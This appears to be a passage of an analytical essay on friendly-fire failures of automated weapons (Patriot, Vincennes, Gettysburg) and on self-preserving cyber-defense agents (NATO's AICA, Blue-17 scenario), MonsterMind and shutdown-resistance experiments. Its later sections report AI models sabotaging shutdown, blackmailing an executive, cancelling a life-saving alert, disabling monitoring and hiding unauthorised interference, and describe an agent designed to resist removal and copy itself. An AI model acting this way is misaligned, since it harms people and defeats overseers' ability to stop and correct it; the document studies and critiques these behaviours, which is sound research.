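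The pilot was defending himself, just as the crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was. Ding notes that coalition pilots had come to fear Patriot because its radars locked on to them so often. A radar that regularly locks on to friendly aircraft gives their pilots a reason to destroy it, so in this case a battery ready to defend itself at any moment may have been less safe than one that was slower to lock on.

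### The F/A-18 and an order that meant more than it said

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a person to check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could track a target and prepare an engagement but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. However, if a target was already on the screen in automatic mode, making the launchers ready amounted to telling the system to fire.

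Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's command post accepted the report. Central Command found that, seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same supposed missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). The agreement between the two batteries made everyone more confident.

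That confidence was misplaced because the two reports may not have been independent. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars were close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a false missile track. A second radar could therefore appear to confirm a false track that it had helped create.

The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The Post's summary says instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status," which fits Hawley's version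 better because it concerns the launchers' readiness. In Hawley's view, the crew probably never knew that they had engaged an aircraft. The interceptor's own seeker found White's jet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed Army sources. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's position. A soldier could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an airplane, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. As in the Tornado shootdown, the crew believed a missile was heading toward them.

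Other people stopped similar mistakes. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs and his crew watched a command post prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. On the night White died, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in his flight change to a missile. They had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to look at the flight data. The next day, the screen at the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had authority to fire by itself, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire.

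The officers farther south needed a longer look at the data, and the crew that had killed White needed a reason to doubt it. Both are weak protection because a battery near the front has less time to examine the data, and soldiers who have learned to dismiss fifteen false missiles may also dismiss a real one.

### What the inquiries blamed

Hawley's 2007 study counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so fratricide made up 18% of the total. Ding gets 25% by also counting the F-16, but no Patriot missile was fired at it, so the lower figure is the better measure of mistaken launches.

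The Defense Science Board looked at the same record and called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. A pilot was very unlikely to be hit, but almost one in five Patriot engagements was a mistake, including the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile.

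Because there were so many flights, even a small error rate was not good enough. If each flight came within range of 25 batteries, there would have been about a million opportunities for error, and a system that misclassified an aircraft once in 500,000 opportunities would still have done so about twice during the war. The actual rate must have been much higher, since Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks.

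The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defense systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone." The crews had trained to trust software built for heavy missile attacks, but they faced nine missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights.

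Hawley's explanation centers on the third of these shortfalls. Michael Vane, the general who asked for his study, described the crew's working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works and then taking over when it fails. Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, but after the Gulf War the Army cut training, put less experienced soldiers at the controls, and taught drills in which the right answer was to react quickly and believe the screen. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Military rules required "positive human control," but in his experience this often meant little more than having a person there.

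Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Contractors wrote the requirements first and let soldiers try the system only near the end, when it was too late to change much. Tests before the war showed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the developers did not fix the fault and the trainers did not tell the crews about it. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, because the poor IFF left them little time or information to overrule the computer.

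The battery that held fire on the second F/A-18 is some evidence against Hawley, although its officers had extra time and the account comes from unnamed sources. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. A crew needed both to think the classification was worth checking, which better training could have encouraged, and to have some way to check it, which a better display could have provided.

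### The changes that followed

The strongest response to the shootdowns came from outside the Army. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This was effectively a stop order, and no Patriot fired again during the war. But Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to obtain approval. The order had therefore largely taken Patriot out of the fight, and the coalition was lucky that no more missiles came.

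That order came only after two shootdowns. Cirincione said that the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first, until it knew why the system was shooting at airplanes. The argument against doing so was that Iraq was still firing missiles, possibly with chemical warheads, and the troops had nothing comparable to protect them. Because they depended on Patriot, it stayed in action for another ten days with a known fault. The standby arrangement was a compromise between stopping Patriot and relying on it, and it failed because an officer had to remember how the two settings worked together.

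British commanders recommended that every aircraft check its IFF response with a controller after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Either change could have revealed the fault that made the Tornado look hostile.

The Army improved the software, added oversight to the chain of people who approve a launch, and began teaching soldiers to question the computer's classification. It also tried a larger command team, having accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. Hawley reports that in an operational test in 2006, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent." In 2017, he wrote that such incidents continued to occur in tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script. The Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot engagements, but training was not much longer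 than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley broadly agrees, but warns that crews can also trust a machine too little. In a large attack, an operator who insists on checking each target may let some missiles through. A battery therefore needs to be able to move between close supervision and near-autonomy as the threat changes, and its crew must always know which setting it is in. White died because his own side's battery could change settings but its crew did not know which one it was in.

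### When people did more of the deciding

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Ding recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing. But the crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, several times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado.

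The Navy blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, the scenario fulfillment that Arkin hopes robots might avoid. Ding thinks the display was at least as important. People made the decision, but the system's design made the right answer hard to find. The display gave the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on the design, remembered shouting at his boss about the missing indicator. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who then asked about the old number would have received data on a descending plane.

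The Gettysburg's crew had bad data as well as bad coordination when they fired at two American jets in December 2024. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the cruiser had returned to the Red Sea only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The Navy found that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the group and lacked "forceful backup," meaning people who had doubts did not press them hard enough. Hawley had found that Patriot crews deferred to a computer, and a similar failure to speak up can leave a captain's mistake uncorrected.

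The most recent large case may not have involved a ground-based missile system. On March 2, 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses," which readers could take to mean missile batteries. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, based on three people familiar with the initial findings. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a single pilot may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

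Those accounts are preliminary. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as losses to friendly fire, but the listing does not establish who fired or why. Iranian aircraft were a real danger at the time. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft that same week. If the reports are right, the pilot was defending his country's airspace, and nothing in them suggests that he thought his own aircraft was under attack, so this kind of mistake can evidently happen without a self-defense motive.

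Another case followed on December 4, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation is under way.

These cases suggest that leaving the decision to people will not prevent fratricide if their information is poor or nobody challenges them. People can also repeat an error quickly, as the Gettysburg's crew did and, if the reports are right, the Kuwaiti pilot did. The cases do not show whether people or software make fewer mistakes, because nobody has counted how often each correctly held fire.

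A software fault, by contrast, may affect every battery with the same software. That makes it more dangerous, but it also lets one crew warn all the others. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion of Iraq. According to an internal Army report that Riggs describes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

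## Cyber-defense agents designed to preserve themselves

A NATO research group has designed software agents that would pass on such warnings unprompted. If an agent found hostile software in a vehicle's navigation computer, it would alert the agents on the vehicle's other computers. The group started work in 2016 under Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. It called its design the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) and wrote that the agent should preserve itself.

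### Why the agent has to survive

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture, Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) starts with a vehicle, ship or drone whose computers an enemy has infected with malware. An ordinary network can send its data to a central team of specialists, who find the intrusion and repair the damage remotely. A vehicle in battle often can't, because the enemy is jamming its radio or because transmitting would reveal its position. Its crew probably lack the skill and time to fight malware, and a drone has no crew. The defense therefore has to be on board and work mostly by itself.

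When attackers expect such an agent, their malware will try to find and destroy it. Kott and colleagues therefore want the agent to hide, resist compromise and be "mindful of the need to exercise self-preservation and self-defense." They also envisage the agent moving or copying itself to another computer, but only under exceptional conditions and within a friendly network.

In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army*, Kott (2018) adds that the robots and smart munitions he expects on the battlefield between 2035 and 2050 could not survive without the cyber agent's protection. A commander who believed that would be very reluctant to switch the agent off, even if it behaved badly.

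The agent might also conclude on its own that it should stay on. AICA's world model includes the agent's own normal and degraded states and the people who communicate with it, and the agent chooses plans by how well they serve its goals. An agent built to this design could therefore meet the conditions for resisting shutdown that Phalanx does not meet.

### Five functions, and where people come in

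The agent starts with sensing and world state identification, in which it collects data about the vehicle's computers and about itself and compares them with patterns it has learned. If something looks wrong, it moves to planning and action selection, where it generates possible responses and picks one by weighing effectiveness, speed and risk against goals such as protecting the crew and completing the mission. In action execution, it carries out the response with administrator privileges and checks whether it worked. In learning, it updates its knowledge from the result. A fifth function, collaboration and negotiation, lets the agent consult other agents, headquarters or a human operator during this process.

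Under the requirements, a human controller must be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions "when a need arises and circumstances permit." In one example, the agent finds a suspicious application and asks headquarters whether to delete it. If an authenticated order comes back, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order, then either agrees or explains why it can't. If no answer comes, the agent decides for itself, so an enemy who jams the radio also removes the human check. Losing contact also transfers authority in Perimeter, but to officers in a bunker.

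Rules of engagement limit the agent's destructive actions, such as deleting software, and confine them to the computer where it resides. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent could still disable a friendly computer or corrupt important data, and they argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the deaths an undefended system might cause. They are less consistent about where the agent may act. Their list of its active defenses includes slowing down and identifying an intruder and, in some circumstances, attacking, which would be hard to do without leaving its own computer.

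Learning poses a subtler problem for human control. Designers could disable learning during missions, limit it to gathering information for later use, or let the agent revise its goals and policies as it fights. Kott and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be allowed to change its goals. An appendix warns against an agent learning that asking headquarters is generally fruitless. But on a battlefield with constant jamming, that lesson would usually be correct, so designers would have to make the agent keep asking despite its own experience.

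One way is to reward the agent for asking. Another appendix, by Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell, describes a simple agent that manages decoy servers and learns from the reward

R is the weighted sum of three ratios, with weights a, b and c. The first is the ratio of attacks on decoys to attacks on real servers, the second is the ratio of resources freed to total resources, and the third is the ratio of justified calls for help to false alarms.

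The letters a, b and c set the weight of each term. The last term is meant to encourage useful calls for help, but it can also discourage caution. Suppose the agent makes eight justified calls and two false ones, for a ratio of 4. A more cautious agent that catches one more real attack but makes nine false calls has a ratio of only 1. The agent would learn to consult people less.

Guarino and his co-authors left self-protection out of their agent for simplicity, though they say a real system would need it. The agent could still run its decoys, so designers can separate defensive work from self-protection, at least in a laboratory.

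### Twenty-eight seconds without headquarters

The most detailed description of AICA operating is a scenario by Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Kott, which the NATO report reprints. In it, an agent called Blue-17 defends a device such as a soldier's phone. The scenario's times are only illustrative.

| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity by malware |
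| 0.22 | It asks headquarters for instructions |
| 3 | With no reply, it asks two neighboring agents |
| 10 | It stops waiting for them |
| 12 | It blocks or redirects the malware's communications |
| 23 | A late reply arrives from one neighbor, Blue-23, with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | It copies itself onto Blue-23's device |

Headquarters has less than three seconds to answer, too little time for a person to read the message, let alone diagnose an infection. Human checks could therefore work only if people completed them beforehand, when they wrote the rules and tested the agent.

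Blue-17 treats the malware quite carefully. Because it is unsure of its diagnosis, it first isolates the malware in a decoy system to observe it. It is much less careful with Blue-23. The invalid signature leads it to conclude that Blue-23 may be compromised, and in the next step the compromise is treated as established without further evidence, though a transmission error could also have spoiled the signature. Blue-17 then overwrites software on another device, which the report's own limit on destructive actions would seem to forbid.

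A system that doubts a stop order may ignore it, as the earlier calculation about forged orders showed. An agent that reasoned like Blue-17 might also treat the sender as an enemy.

De Lucia and his co-authors recognize the danger of agents copying themselves. They mention the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988, and propose that several computers approve each copy before an agent makes it. They also suggest rules that would remove an agent or make it destroy itself if it left its intended network. Those rules would not help an owner who wanted to remove an agent from the computer where it belonged. A controller could presumably do that by modifying the agent or updating its software, but the report lists how and when to overrule an agent's goals among the open research problems.

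### When the owner looks like the enemy

In another of the group's examples, malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment. The agents detect it scanning the network and isolate the affected systems, and the maintenance team finds the malware before the vehicle leaves. People have time to help because nobody is using the vehicle.

A technician who wanted to remove the agent might connect the same kind of equipment, log in as an administrator and start deleting files, as malware would. AICA's basic assumption is that the enemy may already control the computer, so it is reasonable for the agent to distrust orders from that computer, including genuine ones.

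Ordinary antivirus programs have a mild version of this problem. Many resist attempts by malware to switch them off, but an owner with the right password can still uninstall them. An agent can therefore resist an enemy and still obey its owner, provided the owner has something the enemy lacks. On a military platform, that might be a cryptographic key that never enters the computers the agent defends.

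| Requirement | Use against malware | Difficulty for the owner | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay hidden | Malware can't find the agent | The owner may not know where it is running | The owner keeps a register of every copy |
| Resist removal | Malware can't delete the agent | Genuine removal looks like an attack | Separate hardware checks the owner's key and stops the agent |
| Work without contact | Jamming doesn't end the defense | A stop order can't arrive | Permission for destructive actions expires |
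| Copy itself | The defense survives the loss of one computer | Removing one copy leaves the others | The owner approves each copy, and copies expire |
| Learn during missions | The agent adapts to new malware | It may learn to avoid consulting people | Learning can't change the rules for stopping |

Some of these parts already appear in the NATO report, including hardware that protects keys and remote checks that an agent's software is intact. I think the second row is the most important. If a stop order goes to the agent's planning function, the agent can weigh it against the mission, and with an administrator's privileges it may be able to block it. The order should go to a component that the agent can't change. De Lucia and his co-authors want the agent to run outside the operating system it defends, so that malware in that system can't deceive or disable it. The owner's switch needs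 the same kind of separation from the agent.

An enemy could jam the radio until the agent's permission for destructive actions expired, as with any authority that needs renewing. The agent could then keep watching and recording, but it could no longer fight. That may be acceptable for a truck, which can stop, but a drone in flight might crash.

### What later designs kept and what engineers have built

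The later work kept the requirement for self-preservation. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls self-defense and self-preservation "a key responsibility" of the agent, a stronger requirement than being mindful of the need. He still justifies it by the threat from malware, but he adds some limits. The agent should not deceive its operators, and in exceptional cases safety may require it to contact a human controller, enter a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself. Safety would then come before survival, but apparently the agent itself would often have to recognize such cases.

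Kott advises against human intervention while the agent is fighting malware. He compares it to a passenger in a self-driving car grabbing the wheel when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger is out of practice and will probably do worse than the car, and a person would do worse still against malware. He recommends that supervisors instead adjust the agent's goals and constraints deliberately, which they can do while it keeps running.

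The comparison is persuasive for single decisions made in seconds. But a passenger who should leave the wheel alone in an emergency still needs to be able to stop the car if it keeps driving the wrong way. Similarly, a supervisor who can't reliably decide which file to delete may still be good at judging whether an agent has been shutting down friendly computers all morning.

The 2023 version also applies the idea to civilian systems such as self-driving cars and industrial robots. In 2018, the group had answered the old objection to "good viruses," helpful programs that spread by themselves, partly by saying that AICA was only for military use. That argument no longer works, but the group can still argue that the agent spreads only under explicit conditions and among cooperating computers.

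Engineers have built parts of such an agent. In 2018, Kott thought AI could not yet operate intelligently in anything as complex as a real battlefield. The 2019 revised edition of the NATO report describes AHEAD, a related system with prototype decoys and a controller still in development. The report also sets out an eight- or nine-year program that leaves human interaction and trustworthiness to the last phase. I would have put them first, since it is harder to add a reliable off switch to a finished agent. By 2023 there was a prototype of AICA, called AICAproto21, which could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action but was far less capable than Blue-17.

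In their 2026 conference paper *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly describe several kinds of automated defense already in existence. Some detect intrusions with machine learning, and others patch software or quarantine infected systems by themselves. They cite evidence from businesses that such systems can cut repair times by about 78%, but warn that one could cause cascading failures if it overreacted to a harmless event or if an attacker fed it false data. They treat fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems as a risk rather than a current capability, but they also describe attackers' agents that plan operations in several stages and change course when a defense blocks them. The technical obstacle that Kott saw in 2018 has therefore shrunk. Public evidence is a poor guide to what militaries have fielded, because a country with a hidden defensive agent has good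 reason not to announce it.

### MonsterMind and automatic retaliation

AICA would fight mostly on its own side's computers. In 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired about a program called MonsterMind that might strike back at an attacker's computers.

Reports differ on how much Snowden revealed about MonsterMind. Zetter (2014) wrote in Wired that the NSA was developing a system to neutralize foreign cyberattacks instantly, that it could also be used for retaliation, and that details were scant. Wired's profile of Snowden, as quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*, was more definite, saying that MonsterMind would block an attack and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement." SecurityWeek attributed the automatic response to a leaked document, while PBS said the government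 "ran" the program, as if it were already operating. The safest reading is that the NSA was working on automatic detection and blocking. The claim about retaliation is less certain, and these reports don't establish that MonsterMind ever struck back.

Snowden's main objection was that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might then shoot back at a Russian hospital.

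A system that retaliates against cyberattacks has to identify who sent them, while one that only blocks them does not. If a system retaliates against 1,000 serious attacks a year and identifies the source correctly 99% of the time, it will hit the wrong party about ten times a year. Its accuracy may also get worse once other countries know about it. An attacker who only wants to hide has little reason to imitate a particular country, but one who wants two rivals to fight could trigger automatic retaliation with a single convincing forgery.

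Even whether an attack has occurred can be uncertain. Schneier (2014), in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, quotes Snowden's story of an NSA operation that accidentally disabled a router in Syria and knocked the country off the internet. The hackers joked that if they were caught, they could blame Israel. A Syrian system with authority to retaliate would have had to decide whether the router's failure was an attack and, if so, who was responsible.

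The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not have settled how much authority to give MonsterMind. The designers of such a system would have the same military reason to harden it as the builders of a dead hand would.

### The flash war

If two countries had such systems, one mistake could start an exchange that neither government chose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) calls this a flash war, after the stock-market Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators found that one very large sell order started the fall and that high-speed trading programs then joined the selling. Each program responded to real prices,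 but its sales pushed those prices down further for the others.

In the military version, country A's system mistakes a fault for an attack and strikes country B. B's system then detects a real attack and responds, which gives A's system real evidence too. Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If A's responses are a times as large as the attack it has just suffered, and B's are b times as large, then after n rounds the attacks are

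(ab)ⁿ

times their original size. Suppose each side hits back 20% harder and each response takes two seconds. After a minute, or 15 rounds, the attacks are more than 200 times as large as the first. If B instead limits its responses to 60% of what it suffers, they shrink to less than 1% of their original size, even though A has not changed its policy. One careful country can therefore stop this kind of spiral by itself, although its government may worry that restraint looks like weakness.

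Real cyberattacks would not escalate so smoothly. A trading program can sell shares whenever the market is open, but a cyberattack usually needs a weakness that somebody found in advance, so a country may run out of prepared attacks after a few rounds. Fast escalation also requires both countries to have delegated retaliation to their agents, because if officials in one country have to approve each strike, the exchange can go no faster than they do.

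In other respects the comparison understates the danger. Share prices could recover because the companies themselves had barely changed in half an hour, but a damaged power grid or hospital may take far longer to repair. Markets also have an authority that can stop everyone at once. Regulators revised the circuit breakers that halt the whole market after the crash (Defense One, 2015), and individual stocks got breakers too (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law). Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy, wrote in an article excerpted by CNAS (2018) that battlefields lack these fail-safes. He later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a total ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic but that circuit breakers were vital, and that cyber warfare would probably see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI.

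Defense One's essay proposes keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker" and gives Petrov as an example. But Petrov had minutes to decide, and the circuit breakers on stock exchanges work because they stop trading automatically, which gives people time to find out what went wrong.

A country could build the same thing into its own system without anyone else's agreement. After one automatic strike, the system would stop retaliating until an official turned retaliation back on, but it would keep blocking attacks. Stopping retaliation would not leave the country undefended, so neither the commanders nor the software would have much reason to resist it.

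## Experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down

The best-known story of an AI weapon resisting its operator describes a test that never took place. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society meeting about a drone that was assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites but needed a person's approval for each strike. In Hamilton's account, as summarized by PolitiFact, training had reinforced that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so the drone responded to a "no-go" by attacking its operator. After further training not to do this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

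According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society added a correction to its website on June 2. Hamilton had admitted he misspoke, and the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said. The story is therefore no evidence of what an AI system would do, but it illustrates the same argument as Omohundro's chess robot.

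Since then, researchers have given real models opportunities to resist. They tested general-purpose language models rather than weapons, and nearly always in simulated settings.

### Palisade's math problems and robot dog

In May 2025, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported one of the first tests of whether AI models resist being shut down. It asked models to solve easy math problems on a computer, then warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. A model could allow the shutdown and leave its work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and keep working. Researchers call behavior that prevents or delays a shutdown "shutdown resistance."

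Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports early results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

Palisade later extended the study to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026). Critics had objected that the instructions were ambiguous, so Palisade rewrote them to state that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction." Most models then resisted less. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that o3 still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, and that the resistance rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%.

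*The Law of Stop* also points out that models resisted more often when Palisade moved the order to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. This happened even though developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than messages from the user. A navy would naturally put such an order among an agent's standing instructions, so it would need to test that placement rather than assume it is the safest.

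Palisade also told some models that they would never run again after the shutdown. TRT World reports that this made resistance more frequent. *SurvAIval* describes the increase as modest and attributes it to models that already resisted.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later demonstration in which a language model had to patrol a room with a robot dog, watching through the dog's camera. Pressing a large red button would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to give a useful rate, as the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. When the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, it interfered in 2 of 100 simulated trials.

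Of these tests, the patrol is closest to a military task, although nobody was attacking the room. The model could resist because it learned of the shutdown in advance and had enough access to prevent it. A button wired directly to the battery would have worked whatever the model did.

### Unfinished work or a drive to survive

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the math test revealed little about self-preservation, because its instructions conflicted. The model had to finish the problems and allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, and it was unclear which mattered more. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

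| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes without any earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| The instructions say that a notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| The instructions put allowing shutdown above everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
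| The notice comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% failure rate looks worse than it is because the researchers counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless ones such as saving work. It is therefore not comparable with Palisade's counts of sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when the instructions gave shutdown priority, in 500 runs of each version.

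Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning referred to the need to finish its task or save its progress. In a third of the failures in the first version, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

Palisade largely agreed. It had never claimed that a drive to survive explained the results, and it also thought the models were mainly trying to finish their task. But it said the same wording had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested, and that someone who searches long enough can find wording that removes almost any particular behavior. Palisade accepted that such a search can also find wording that produces a behavior, but said it had found its original result on about the second attempt.

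I think DeepMind's explanation is right for this test, but it is less reassuring about defensive systems than it seems, because the machine in the stop-order calculation also ignores orders for the sake of its task rather than its own survival. Still, if resistance comes from conflicting instructions, the owners can reduce it by stating which instruction comes first. A model that valued its own survival might ignore that statement too.

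Even a clear priority leaves some risk. When a test produces no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate at three divided by the number of runs, which here is 0.3%. If a fleet's operators issued 1,000 stop orders a year, about three could be ignored. The math test also doesn't cover forged stop orders, because nobody gains by interrupting a model that is solving math problems.

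### A model in control of emergency alerts

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a harsher set of tests in June 2025. Salib (2025) recounts in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that the company put 16 models from several developers to work on a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of the five leading models Fortune lists, at 79%.

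The blackmail is harder to attribute to an unfinished task in one version of the experiment. Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have the same goals and perform better, yet blackmail remained common. No model attempted it in control runs with no threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4's written reasoning still referred to its job, including the concerns that nobody could verify the new system's priorities and that Claude would lose all ability to advance its mandate.

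In the most extreme scenario, Kyle is stuck in a server room while the oxygen runs out. An automatic alert is on its way to the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. If the alert goes through, Kyle survives and replaces the model. The software developer Simon Willison lists how often ten models canceled the alert. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1, and averaged about 60%. GPT-4.5 canceled it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did so 65% of the time.

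In Anthropic's scenario, the power to cancel alerts was intended for drills, according to VentureBeat. Nuclear early warning also needs someone between the sensors and the responders with the authority to declare an alarm false, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980. Software given that authority could also cancel a real alarm.

The motive in these experiments is harder to apply to a warning system, which would gain nothing by hiding an attack that might destroy it. The system might have a reason to hide its own faults, though, if its owners would replace it once they knew. In *SurvAIval*, agents resisted more often when they had to report their own fault than when they had to accept shutdown.

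Anthropic called the alert scenario "extremely contrived." The tests gave the models few options besides accepting replacement or harming somebody. In some versions of the blackmail scenario, for example, the emails showed that Kyle's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. A defending agent would usually have milder options, such as complying and reporting its objection.

The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it said it was being evaluated. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real use. This is possible, but Anthropic did not assign those beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

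### What newer models do

AI companies now report such tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The blackmail test first became public in the card for Claude Opus 4. Chin describes an earlier example from December 2024, when the evaluation group Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when given a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1% without the strong wording. Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test.

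A good score on a familiar test may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new scenarios in which models misbehave. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and its managers have decided to go ahead anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the twelve models never interfered secretly, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Twenty runs without a failure can't show that a model is safe, because one that misbehaves 10% of the time would get that result about one time in eight.

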